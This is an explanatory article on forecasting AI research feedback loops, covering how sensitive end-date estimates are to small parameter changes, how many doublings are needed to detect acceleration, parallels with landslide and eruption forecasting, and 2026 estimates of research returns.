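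An example with two fields shows how this can happen. Suppose AI labour equals software efficiency multiplied by chip performance, and both software and chip research use it. With the Cobb–Douglas form in each field, progress accelerates if AI's share of the research multiplied by r, summed over the two fields, exceeds 1. Suppose also that AI does all the software research, where r is only 0.9. On its own, that loop would not accelerate. Returns have been much higher in chip research, where Forethought puts r at about 5 for graphics processors between 2006 and 2022, though it thinks the figure may be somewhat too high. If AI does just 5% of the chip research, the sum is 0.9 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.15, and software doublings begin to shorten. They shorten slowly, by about 2% each in the long run if λ = 1. The calculation also assumes that a better chip speeds up research as soon as it is designed,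 with no delay for manufacturing.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation with a similar degree of automation, calibrated to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5% automation in other sectors, their model reached its end date within six years. They call the simulation simple, and the date depends on both the initial growth rates and the strength of the loops. They also found that the result holds despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough. Tadepalli's capability condition is the same requirement applied to software research alone, where the human share of the work has to shrink fast enough to keep up with the growing supply of AI labour.

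## How much does the answer change if the feedback is slightly stronger or weaker?

The time left before the end date becomes more sensitive to the shrink ratio q as q approaches 1. An error of 0.01 in q changes the time left by about 2% at q = 0.5 and by about 20% at q = 0.95. At q = 1 there is no end date. The time needed to reach a given level of capability is much less sensitive to q.

### Why errors grow as q approaches 1

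If the doubling that has just finished took a time d, the time remaining is

d(q + q² + q³ + …) = d·q/(1 − q)

Raising q by 1% makes the next doubling 1% longer, the one after that about 2% longer, and the k-th about k% longer. The total grows by the average of these percentages, weighted by the length of each doubling. At q = 0.5, the first few doublings take up nearly all the time, so the average is low. At q = 0.95, the twentieth doubling still takes more than a third of d, so distant doublings raise the average.

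Calculus gives its exact value. The derivative of ln(q/(1 − q)) with respect to ln q is

1 + q/(1 − q) = 1/(1 − q)

so a 1% change in q changes the time remaining by about 1/(1 − q) percent. That is 2% at q = 0.5, 10% at 0.9 and 20% at 0.95.

This rule works only for small changes, and when q is close to 1, even a 1% change is too large. If q rises by 1% from 0.99, to 0.9999, the time remaining becomes about 100 times as long. If q falls by 1%, the time roughly halves. Further from 1, raising q still changes the time remaining more than lowering it by the same amount. The time is 5.7 times d at q = 0.85, 9 times d at 0.9, and 19 times d at 0.95.

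The same thing happens when the returns to research effort, r, approach 1. Since ε = λ(1 − 1/r), the time remaining is

current doubling time × r/(λ(r − 1) ln 2)

and a 1% change in r changes it by about 1/(r − 1) percent, whatever the value of λ. Suppose the current doubling time is 6 months and λ = 1. Lowering r from 2 to 1.9 moves the end date from 17 months away to 18. Lowering it from 1.2 to 1.1 moves the end date from 52 months away to 95, and lowering it by another 0.1 removes the end date.

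Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07 for the efficiency returns falls in this sensitive region. With the same doubling time and λ, r = 1.07 would put the end date 132 months away, 1.08 would put it 117 months away, and 1.06 would put it 153 months away. Tadepalli's 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so the end date could be as close as 14 months away or might never come.

### One date wrong by ten days

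In the earlier example, doublings of 120 and 105 days put the end date 735 days away. Suppose each length could be wrong by ten days. If the true lengths were 130 and 95 days, the end date would be only 258 days away. If they were 110 and 115 days, the doublings would be getting longer and there would be no end date.

A single dating mistake can produce two errors in opposite directions, because the second doubling begins when the first ends. Placing the date between them ten days too early makes the first doubling ten days too short and the second ten days too long. If the date is too late instead, an error of 7.5 days is enough to make two equal doublings look like an acceleration from 120 days to 105. Errors in the same direction matter less, since lengths of 130 and 115 days would give 882 days, and 110 and 95 would give 602.

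Researchers who fit curves with end dates to other kinds of data have the same difficulty. Li and colleagues recount that in 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, but a month before that date the population was still finite. A later study, *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, tried end dates from 2030 or 2040 to 2050 or 2060. It reports a large uncertainty, partly because growth fluctuated widely around the fitted curve.

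*Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions* (2010), a paper on stock market crashes, calls the end date of such a fit a "sloppy" parameter because it can move a long way when the data change slightly. The paper argues that the 80% confidence windows other researchers had proposed for crash dates were very likely too narrow. It also warns that how far the date moves under small changes to the data does not necessarily measure its true uncertainty. So we should not read the spread from 258 days to never as a confidence interval, although it shows how little two doublings can establish.

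Data from closer to the end date would help. *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes* notes that physicists who study critical points work hard to measure as close to them as possible, because estimates from further away are so sensitive to noise. In an accelerating research loop, however, the best data would arrive when little time was left to use them.

### A fixed number of further doublings

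For a level of capability that is K doublings away, the sum stops after K terms:

d(q + q² + … + q^K) = d·q(1 − q^K)/(1 − q)

At q = 1 every doubling takes the same time, so the left-hand side is Kd, even though the right-hand side becomes 0/0. The next table compares the end date with the time needed to reach a target ten doublings away, a 1,024-fold rise. Times are in multiples of d.

| Shrink ratio q | Time to the end date | Effect of a 1% change in q | Time to ten more doublings | Effect of a 1% change in q |
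|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2% | 1.0 | 2% |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 3.3% | 2.3 | 3.0% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 10% | 5.9 | 4.6% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 20% | 7.6 | 5.1% |
| 1 | no end date | – | 10 | 5.5% |
| 1.05 | no end date | – | 13.2 | 5.9% |

The time for ten doublings changes smoothly as q passes 1. A 1% rise in q still makes the k-th doubling about k% longer, but k now stops at 10. At q = 1 all ten doublings take equally long, so the total rises by the average of 1% through 10%, or about 5.5%.

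With the doublings of 120 and 105 days, the next ten would take 542 days. If the true lengths were 130 and 95 days, the next ten would take 247 days, and if they were 110 and 115 days, 1,481 days. That is still a sixfold range, so the forecast is imprecise, but even the slowest case now gives a date. For a target three doublings away, the central estimate is 243 days and the other two are 157 and 377 days.

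The answer depends more on q as the target gets further away. As q goes from 0.95 to 1.05, the time for three doublings rises from 2.7 to 3.3 times d, while the time for a hundred doublings rises from 19 to about 2,700 times d. At q = 0.95, the hundredth doubling comes just before the end date.

A target for the *pace* of progress is different, even though it is also finite. Chan and colleagues forecast that the pace of AI progress will increase tenfold in about 17 months. On a smooth curve with a constant q below 1, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left, so it is ten times as high once nine-tenths of that time has passed, whatever the value of q. The date of a tenfold pace is therefore exactly as sensitive to q as the end date.

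Chan and colleagues' ratio, q, is about 0.76. At that value, nine doublings raise the pace slightly more than tenfold, so the two targets are reached at nearly the same time. With weaker feedback, the tenfold pace takes longer to reach than nine doublings. If the first doubling still takes 4.5 months but q is 0.9, nine doublings take 28 months and reaching the tenfold pace takes 40.5. At q = 0.95, the figures are 33 and 81 months. At q = 1, nine doublings take 40.5 months and the pace never changes.

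What to forecast therefore depends on the decision. Someone preparing for a specific capability needs to forecast how long AI will take to reach it. A regulator worried that progress will outrun its yearly reviews needs to forecast the pace of progress, which is more uncertain. When q is clearly below 1, the end date is a useful outer limit for both forecasts. The probability that q is below 1 is more informative than any date about whether doubling times will keep shrinking at all.

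### Averaging over an uncertain ratio

A forecaster who is unsure of q might try to average the time remaining over its possible values. Suppose the latest doubling took 6 months, and five values of q are equally likely.

| Shrink ratio q | Probability | Time to the end date | Time to ten more doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20% | 14 months | 14 months |
| 0.8 | 20% | 24 months | 21 months |
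| 0.9 | 20% | 54 months | 35 months |
| 0.95 | 20% | 114 months | 46 months |
| 1.05 | 20% | no end date | 79 months |

The time to the end date has no finite mean, because one of the five cases never reaches an end date. The median is 54 months, counting "never" as longer than any finite time. A fair summary would include that median, a 60% chance of an end date within 54 months, and a 20% chance of no end date. The time for ten more doublings has a mean of 39 months and a median of 35, and either is a fair summary.

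The four cases with an end date average 51.5 months, which is misleading because it excludes the slowest case. This average is also sensitive to small changes in q. If the fourth value of q were 0.99 instead of 0.95, the average would jump to 171.5 months, while the median of all five cases would stay at 54. The mean time for ten more doublings would rise only from 39 months to 41.

If ε has a continuous distribution, the mean time remaining may be infinite even when the cases without an end date are left out. For a given current doubling time, the time remaining is proportional to 1/ε. Suppose that all values of ε just above zero are about equally likely. The range from 0.025 to 0.05 is then about half as probable as the range from 0.05 to 0.1, but its waiting times are twice as long, so both ranges add about the same amount to the mean. The same is true of each of the infinitely many ranges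 produced by continuing to halve ε, so the mean is infinite.

Li and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which the chance of waiting longer than a time t eventually falls only in proportion to 1/t. In their example, the current doubling time is 4.5 months, and the logarithm of r has a bell-shaped distribution that gives r a 90% chance of lying between 0.727 and 2.094. The probability that r exceeds 1 is then 74%. If it does, the median time to the end date is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and about half that, 7.4%, of more than ten.

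The median of 17.3 months covers only the cases that have an end date. If we include the other 26% and count their times as infinite, the median rises to about 27 months. On the same assumptions, the median time for ten further doublings is 22 months, and the middle 90% of outcomes run from 6 months to 11 years. Averages are well behaved when the target is finite, but the range is still wide because we don't know r well.

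A median end date exists only if more than half of the probability lies below q = 1. In Tadepalli's simulations, both conditions for a lasting acceleration hold in 49% of the draws, so the median outcome is no end date. One could still give the probability of an end date within, say, five years.

### Ord's warning about the threshold

Ord warns that these feedback loops are "exquisitely sensitive" to small differences near the threshold, while measurements of AI capability are "rough and noisy". He concludes that if the measured values are anywhere near the threshold, it will be extremely hard to work out what happens next.

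Ord compares growth laws that include the exponents 0.999, 1 and 1.001 in dA/dt = kA^(1+ε). The first gives growth like time to the power of 1,000, the second gives exponential growth, and the third gives a curve with an end date. We could not distinguish these exponents by measuring AI progress, so Ord is right that the long-run behaviour would remain unknown.

For a finite target, however, the difference hardly matters. If the current doubling time is a year, the exponent of 1.001 puts the end date about 1,440 years away, but all three exponents give ten doublings in about ten years, with dates less than a month apart. A hundred doublings, a rise by a factor of about 10³⁰, would take 97 years with the highest exponent and 103.5 with the lowest. The sensitivity Ord describes is real, but this close to the threshold it concerns levels of capability that no one has reason to forecast.

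Realistic errors in ε are much larger than 0.001, and they also change the time needed to reach finite targets. With a current doubling time of a year, ten doublings take 5.4 years if ε is 0.2 and 21.6 years if it is −0.2. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems choose research experiments, examines a fuller forecasting model, the AI Futures Model from the group behind *AI 2027*. In that model, the speed of progress after AI has taken over all coding similarly depends heavily on how quickly AI systems' judgement about experiments improves.

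Ord's other warning, which is harder to answer, is that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an end date unless we already know the mathematical form of the growth law. The time to reach a level is the sum of the times taken by all the small gains along the way. For an end date, that sum continues to infinity, so it includes levels far beyond any data. The time to reach a finite target depends only on the growth rates up to that target.

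We can compare the power law at ε = 0.2 with Ord's equation, dA/dt = kA log(A), which has no end date. Both curves have a current doubling time of 6 months, and the starting level of the second is set so that a 1% rise in A raises the growth rate by 0.2% in both. The power law reaches infinity after 43 months, when Ord's curve has risen about 5,400-fold. Ten doublings take 32 months under the power law and 38 under Ord's equation. Three doublings take 14.7 and 15.1 months, a difference of about ten days, which is no larger than the dating error that made the 735-day estimate so unreliable.

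## How many doublings must pass before the shortening can be measured?

If doubling times vary by about 20% around their trend, an observer needs about ten doublings to detect that each is 5% shorter than the last, about six if each is 10% shorter, and only two if each is half as long. Stronger feedback can therefore be detected sooner, but it leaves less time before the end date.

### A trend against its scatter

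If doubling times shrink by a constant ratio q, so that each doubling takes q times as long as the one before, the logarithms of their lengths plotted in order lie on a straight line with slope ln q. Measured lengths scatter around that line because progress is uneven and nobody can date doublings exactly. Let s be the standard deviation of the logarithms around the line. At s = 0.2, a typical doubling is about 20% longer or shorter than its trend value.

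An observer can fit a line to n doublings and ask how precisely the data fix its slope. The answer depends on s and on how far the doublings spread out from the middle of the series. For five doublings, the squared distances from the middle one are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, which add up to 10. For n doublings, they add up to n(n² − 1)/12. Dividing s by the square root of this sum gives the typical error in the slope:

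standard error = s·√(12/(n(n² − 1)))

We call the shortening measurable once the slope is more than two standard errors below zero. If the doublings were really equally long, scatter alone would produce such a slope about 2% of the time.

With four doublings and s = 0.2, twice the standard error is 0.18. At q = 0.8, the slope is −0.22, which is steep enough to be measured. At q = 0.9, it is only −0.11, so the observer has to wait for the sixth doubling. The next table gives the results for a first doubling of 12 months.

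| Shrink ratio q | Doublings needed | Time they take | Rise in capability by then | Time remaining | Time remaining as a multiple of the first doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 96 months | 1,024-fold | 144 months | 12 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 56 months | 64-fold | 64 months | 5.3 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 35 months | 16-fold | 25 months | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 26 months | 8-fold | 14 months | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 18 months | 4-fold | 6 months | 0.5 |

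If a safeguard takes a year to put in place, people who wait for this evidence before starting will finish just in time at q = 0.7 and six months too late at q = 0.5.

Even these figures are somewhat optimistic, because they mark the point where the true slope first exceeds the threshold, and scatter can still hide a real trend there. At that point, the observer has only a 58% to 70% chance of having detected the shortening. For a 90% chance, the observer needs 13, 8, 5, 4 and 3 doublings, from the weakest feedback to the strongest. Less than ten months then remain at q = 0.7, and three months at q = 0.5.

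The shortest cases also assume that s is known beforehand. A line always passes exactly through two points, so two doublings give no information about scatter, and three give very little. An observer who has to estimate s from the same doublings needs a stricter threshold to keep false alarms equally rare. The threshold is 14 standard errors with three doublings, 4.5 with four and 2.4 with ten. If the estimate of s is 0.2, detection takes 11, 7, 5, 5 and 4 doublings. At q = 0.5, that leaves only six weeks. Doublings from before AI took part in the research could supply an earlier estimate of s, if the scatter has not changed since.

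With better measurement, an observer can detect the shortening after fewer doublings. Halving s from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces the number needed from ten to six at q = 0.95 and from six to four at q = 0.9. At q = 0.9, the observer detects the shortening 15 months sooner.

Checking after every doubling makes the result less reliable, because each check is another chance for a false alarm. Nine checks, from the second doubling to the tenth, could raise the overall probability of a false alarm from 2% to as much as 20%.

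### Why one short doubling is weak evidence

The formula assumes that errors in different doublings are independent, but misplacing the boundary between two doublings lengthens one and shortens the other by the same amount. A 10-day error therefore changes the difference between them by 20 days, so two equal doublings of 120 days can look like an acceleration from 130 days to 110.

A third doubling would help expose the mistake of inferring a steady shortening from two doublings that took 130 and then 110 days. If the third takes 120 days, the times no longer fall steadily.

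Over a longer series, errors from misplaced boundaries largely cancel. If they are the only source of scatter, the correct standard error for n doublings is about √(3/n) times the formula's, which makes it 22% larger for two doublings but 45% smaller for ten. But if progress is uneven and slow periods tend to follow slow periods, a few long doublings and then a few short ones can look like a trend, and the formula will overstate the evidence for it.

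### Three causes with the same early numbers

Even if we were certain that the doublings had become shorter, the research loop would be only one possible reason. A new training method might have sped up progress once, or companies might be increasing spending on researchers and computing power faster than before. The following table compares the three explanations.

In the middle column, AI contributes nothing to research, and Jones's equation applies with λ = 1 and β = 0.6. Research inputs double every 20 months at first, which makes software efficiency double every 12 months. After the first doubling, investors increase their spending so that inputs double every 10 months. The doubling time for efficiency then falls gradually toward 6 months.

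| Doubling | One-time speed-up | Faster growth of outside inputs | Research loop with q = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 10.2 months | 10.2 months |
| 3 | 6 months | 8.2 months | 8.7 months |
| 4 | 6 months | 7.3 months | 7.4 months |
| 5 | 6 months | 6.8 months | 6.3 months |
| 6 | 6 months | 6.5 months | 5.3 months |
| 8 | 6 months | 6.2 months | 3.8 months |

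After two doublings, the one-time speed-up looks like a halving series with an end date at month 24. With s = 0.2, the series 12, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 passes the trend test at every doubling from the second to the sixth, because the long first doubling pulls the fitted line down. At the sixth, the line still implies q = 0.91. Testing only the doublings after the suspected jump avoids this problem. Those doublings stay level if there was only a one-time speed-up and keep shrinking if a loop is also operating, but the observer has to start counting again from the first short doubling.

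Outside inputs are harder to rule out. The middle and right-hand columns differ by at most about 5% for the first four doublings, and both pass the trend test at the fifth. Yet after the fourth doubling, about 38 months from the start, the loop has an end date 42 months away and the other series has none. By the eighth doubling, the two lengths differ by 60%, so waiting would eventually distinguish the two series in this example. But if spending kept growing faster and faster, the doublings could keep shrinking without any loop.

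The growth rate of capability, A, is proportional to X^λ A^ε, where X is the outside inputs. If ε is positive, growth speeds up as A rises even when X stays fixed, so the acceleration is self-sustaining. Records of the inputs are therefore as important as records of capability.

Estimating λ and ε separately requires periods in which X and A move differently. Suppose X doubles every time A does, and the growth rate rises by a fifth each time. The data then fix only the sum λ + ε, at about 0.26. If spending stopped growing, the acceleration would continue if λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.16, but each doubling would take longer than the last if λ = 1 and ε = −0.74. A pause in spending growth would distinguish the two cases, as would comparing companies with equally good AI systems but different budgets.

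*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) finds that a loop can already be amplifying improvements before any acceleration is visible. The paper likewise recommends measuring the feedback and the rising difficulty of research over successive development cycles instead of relying on the slope of a benchmark.

### The inverse-rate method

Another way to look for an end date is to plot the inverse of the growth rate. For the power law, inserting the solution for A into the growth rate kA^ε gives

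1/(growth rate) = ε(t* − t)

Plotted against time, the reciprocal of the growth rate is a straight line that reaches zero at the end date, whatever the value of ε. With ε = 0.4 and a current doubling time of six months, it starts at 8.7 months and falls by 0.4 months per month, reaching zero after the 21.6 months found earlier. The lengths of completed doublings also fall on a straight line that reaches zero at the end date, if each length is plotted at the date the doubling ended.

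On this plot, a one-time speed-up appears as a drop followed by a level stretch. Faster growth of outside inputs can produce a curve that falls, then levels off above zero. Ord's equation dA/dt = kA log(A) gives a curve that keeps falling but flattens, and never reaches zero. Early on, all three can look like the straight line.

Researchers have used such extrapolations to forecast landslides for decades. Intrieri, Carlà and Gigli report in *Forecasting the time of failure of landslides at slope-scale* that the Japanese researcher Saito published a version in 1969 that needs only the dates at which a slope has moved three equally spaced distances. The calculation from three successive dates described earlier is the same method with ln A in place of the distance moved, since each doubling adds the same amount to ln A.

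*A Method to Predict the Time of Slope Failure Caused by Rainfall* (Fukuzono, 1985) introduced the inverse-rate plot. Fukuzono built large model slopes of loam and sand and sprayed them with artificial rain until they collapsed. In the final stage, the acceleration of the surface was proportional to its velocity raised to a power α, usually between 1.5 and 2.2. If α = 2, the inverse of the velocity falls in a straight line to zero at the time of collapse.

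Voight (1988), in *A method for prediction of volcanic eruptions*, extended the relation to other signs of approaching failure, such as earthquakes and gas emissions. Voight and Cornelius (1991), in *Prospects for eruption prediction in near real-time*, then showed in hindsight how forecasters might have used the plot to predict two episodes of dome growth at Mount St Helens and two explosive eruptions at Redoubt, in Alaska.

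The power-law model of a research loop corresponds exactly to α = 2, because its growth rate increases at a rate proportional to the square of the growth rate. Ord's equation corresponds to α = 1, which gives no end date. Measuring α is therefore one way to test whether the power law is the right model.

### Its record with landslides and volcanoes

Rose and Hungr, in *Forecasting Potential Slope Failure in Open Pit Mines*, report that the method predicted three large slope failures, of 1 to 18 million cubic metres, between two weeks and three months ahead. But Intrieri and colleagues note that few applications involved forecasts made before the event, and that few papers compared methods.

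Bell, Naylor and colleagues (2011), in *Forecasting volcanic eruptions and other material failure phenomena*, wrote that nobody had formally evaluated the method's performance. They simulated 200 accelerating sequences with a little measurement noise, all ending in failure on day 1,000. Throughout the last third of the record, the standard straight-line fit predicted failure too early in every simulation. Applied to the earthquakes before Etna's 1989 eruption, it routinely predicted dates that had already passed.

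The error comes from inverting the rates. If a true rate of 10 is measured as 5 half the time and 15 the other half, the average rate is correct, but the average inverse is 0.133 instead of 0.1. This error is largest early in the sequence, when the rate is low compared with the noise, so the line starts too high and falls too steeply. Bell and colleagues avoided most of the error by fitting a curve to the rates themselves, although their forecasts for Etna were still too early. Inverting AI growth rates estimated from noisy benchmark scores is likely to produce a similar bias.

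Assuming the wrong value of α causes a different error. A formula by Hao, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudoprospective forecasting of failure time*, implies that if a forecaster extends the most recent trend as if α were 2, the predicted time remaining is α − 1 times the true value. Over Fukuzono's range for α, from 1.5 to 2.2, the prediction would be between 0.5 and 1.2 times the true value.

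Hao and colleagues propose a correction that does not require knowing α. The forecaster records each predicted date as it is revised. These dates approach the true one along a straight line, which the forecaster extends until the predicted date equals the current date. Under Ord's equation, the predicted date would move one day later each day, so the two would never meet. This makes the correction a useful check on any claimed end date, but the method assumes that α stays constant. Intrieri and colleagues cite studies of volcanoes in which α rose from about 1 to about 2 as the rock fractured, so the early data in those cases gave little sign of a finite failure time.

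Forecasting in real time is harder than explaining a complete record. In *Real-time eruption forecasting using the material Failure Forecast Method*, Boué, Lesage and colleagues (2015) studied explosions at Volcán de Colima in Mexico. When a single phase of accelerating earthquakes came before the explosion, their forecasts were accurate and reliable once about 80% of the sequence had passed. Sequences with several phases were harder to forecast. In a research loop with q = 0.8 and a first doubling of 12 months, 80% of the series would take 48 months, leaving 12 months.

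A larger test, *Performance of the 'Material Failure Forecast Method' in real-time situations*, covered 64 sequences of earthquakes that preceded eruptions at Colima, Piton de la Fournaise on Réunion, and Merapi in Indonesia. Of these sequences, 62% were suitable for the method. The method successfully forecast half of the eruptions in hindsight but only 36% in real time. Among the cases that met the study's criteria for a reliable forecast, the real-time success rate was 83%, so a forecaster can use them to judge when to trust a result. But all 64 sequences ended in an eruption, so the percentages don't measure how often the method would predict an eruption that never came.

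*Probabilistic enhancement of the Failure Forecast Method using a stochastic differential equation* (2018) warns about "arrested" eruptions, in which a volcano produces the usual warning signs but the magma never reaches the surface. *Predictability of Volcano Eruption* gives false-alarm figures for a simpler rule, which raises an alarm when the average number of earthquakes over five days exceeds a threshold. At Piton de la Fournaise, this rule caught 65% of the eruptions with alarms in force 20% of the time, but more than 90% of the alarms were false. This shows how misleading raised activity alone can be, but the rate does not apply to the inverse-rate method, which uses the shape of the acceleration as well as its size.

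An acceleration that fits the straight line well can also end without a collapse. On 11 March 2018, radar showed the Marano landslide in Italy accelerating strongly, and its inverse velocity fell almost in a straight line (R² = 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect fit) that pointed to about 22:15 that evening. Intrieri and colleagues report that the landslide reached its maximum speed at roughly that time, then kept moving at a constant rate of about 2.3 metres a day. Two days later, it slowed down. The method correctly predicted when the acceleration would end, but not what would follow. An end date for AI research could likewise correctly predict when the acceleration ends, with progress then settling at a fast but constant pace.

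In open-pit mines, where radar watches the walls continuously, predicted collapse times can be off by only hours. *Analysis of failures in open pit mines and consideration of the uncertainty* (Cabrejo-Liévano, 2013) examined 74 collapses. Even with velocities calculated over one hour, 5% of collapses on one type of wall came at least eight and a half hours before the predicted time, according to error figures in *Failures in Open-Pit Mines and Uncertainty when Predicting Collapses*, an article from the author's employer, GroundProbe. Most of the unsuccessful forecasts used velocities calculated over 24 hours. The longer period made it easier to detect an approaching collapse early, but it gave a less accurate time. Averaging AI progress over a year to reduce the scatter involves the same trade-off.

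Outside inputs also affect landslide forecasts. Kristensen (2021) notes that forecasts from inverse velocity assume constant external conditions, but some unstable slopes, such as La Saxe in Italy and Jettan in Norway, speed up every year when the snow melts. A post by the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2016) describes similar temporary speedups of the Preonzo rockslide after rainfall. A forecaster who extrapolates from the spring months alone can mistake a seasonal change for the start of a collapse.

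A forecast can still be right when conditions change. Fukuzono's predictions were correct even though artificial rain had triggered the collapses. People living below a slope need to know when it will collapse, whether the cause is rain or spreading cracks. The cause matters more in AI research, because an acceleration that depends on rising budgets will fade when budgets stop rising.

Landslide researchers can also compare a new slope with dozens of earlier ones. α is usually close to 2 in the measured values that Intrieri and colleagues collected, which justifies drawing a straight line before researchers have much data from the new slope. AI research has no such collection because nobody has yet observed a research loop from its first shortened doubling to the end of its acceleration.

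## How strong is the feedback in AI research estimated to be?

For AI software, central estimates of r, the returns to research effort, mostly lie between 1 and 2. That would be enough to keep doubling times shrinking if AI did all the research and computing power were not a bottleneck. If research depends heavily on computing power, the same data imply an r below 1. AI does only part of the research today, and in a rough calibration from September 2026, the feedback is about 0.6 of the strength needed to keep doubling times shrinking, so the model has no end date at that value.

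### Two growth rates, both poorly measured

When progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Humans did most of the past research, so the method assumes that AI researchers would face the same diminishing returns.

Analysts measure efficiency by comparing how much computing power models from different years needed in training to reach the same level of performance. Forethought relies on an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. If research effort doubles every 12 months, r could be anywhere from 0.86 to 2.4 based on that interval alone.

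Some estimates cover only pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns from a large body of text, while others cover every stage of development. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates and assume that research effort triples each year. The last column is calculated from their figures by dividing the logarithm of each growth factor by the logarithm of 3.

| What the estimate covers | Growth in efficiency per year | Implied r |
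|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small scale | 1.5-fold | 0.37 |
| Pretraining, largest scale | 2.5-fold | 0.83 |
| Pretraining, an earlier estimate | 3-fold | 1 |
| All stages | 3.5-fold | 1.14 |
| All stages, a 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

Research effort is also hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues define its growth as the average growth of three inputs, weighted by what companies spend on each: human researchers, computing power for experiments, and computing power to run AI systems that do research. Staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, but they include people who do no research. The total supply of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. There are almost no public data on the third input, which may now be growing much faster than the other two. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding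 by AI had risen 100-fold in six months.

Forethought measures effort by the number of researchers and looks at several fields. Its most relevant figure is Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition, where r has a median of 1.4 and a 5th-to-95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. For algorithms in general, Forethought divides a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by 7% annual growth in programming jobs and computer science degrees, and gets an r of about 4. It warns readers not to put much trust in this last figure. The warning is justified because few programmers spend their time inventing algorithms.

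Forethought then adjusts for what these figures leave out. Techniques applied after pretraining might double r, and so might new abilities that efficiency measures don't capture. With both adjustments, its best guess for r is roughly 1 to 4. But all the historical progress happened while computing power was growing quickly, and some of it may have depended on that growth. Forethought therefore lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a loop that runs on fixed hardware. These adjustments are judgements, and they change r by more than switching from image recognition to most of the other fields would.

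### Papers as a measure of research effort

In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field and combined it with existing estimates of how fast software efficiency had grown. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models.

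The uncertainty is large. Chan and colleagues give the three 90% intervals as 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last, for language models, lies entirely above 1. Li and colleagues used the first interval for their distribution of end dates.

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge two weaknesses in their data. Papers on language models miss ideas borrowed from other fields, such as the residual connections in today's models, which drew heavily on work in computer vision. The researchers also had only an average growth rate for efficiency, not a year-by-year record, so they had to assume steady progress. They think this assumption has weak support, and that the arrival of models trained to reason at length may have marked an acceleration.

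Ho and Whitfill also estimated effort from one company's inputs. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency in the field grew about threefold. Ho and Whitfill give computing power a weight of two-thirds. In natural logarithms, effort grew by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15 a year and efficiency by 1.1. Dividing efficiency growth by effort growth gives an r of 0.96.

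This estimate is half the highest one from papers and, unlike that one, is below the threshold. It is probably too low, because OpenAI also uses ideas from academic research, where staff and computing power have grown more slowly. Including academia would lower the measured growth of research effort and raise r. Nobody knows by how much, because there is no good record of how much computing power academics used.

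### The loop in 2026

An estimate of r alone cannot tell us whether the loop is accelerating now, because AI does not yet do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore estimate the strength of the whole loop. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, and multiply three factors:

loop strength = r × (research gain per index point) × (index points per unit of efficiency)

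The gains in research and efficiency are in natural logarithms. Acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1.

They set r to 1 because they take both efficiency and research effort to have tripled each year. For the last factor, they compare models trained with different amounts of computing power and find a gain of about 6.5 index points per unit, or 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that doubling software efficiency is worth as much as doubling computing power.

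The remaining factor is how much more research gets done when models improve by one point. Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence for it, so they calculate the threshold it would have to reach, which is 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. To meet that threshold, switching to Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

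To see how the actual gain compares, they start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more, and Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, or 0.087 in natural logarithms, so

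loop strength = 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56

In the earlier model of partial automation, this is the same as giving AI a share f of 0.56 when the threshold, 1/r, is 1. With human labour and computing power fixed, each doubling of efficiency would take 35% longer than the last if λ = 1, and 16% longer if λ = 0.5, so there is no end date. Doublings may still get shorter for a while if companies keep adding people and chips faster than before.

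The fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. It is based on the staff's own impressions, and labour is only one of the inputs to research. With a twofold gain, the feedback strength would be 0.28. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising. If AI had made staff only 1.2 times as productive after the first eight points and four times as productive after all 16, the loop would have been at 0.98 over the last eight, almost at the threshold.

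The result depends just as much on r. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate in the table above, and research effort still triples, r is 2.1 and the loop is at 1.18. The same fourfold gain would then be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. So the calibration gives some reason to think that the loop is still below its threshold, but it is not a reliable measure of how far below. In a note published by METR, Whitfill and Cunningham, who both worked on the paper, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

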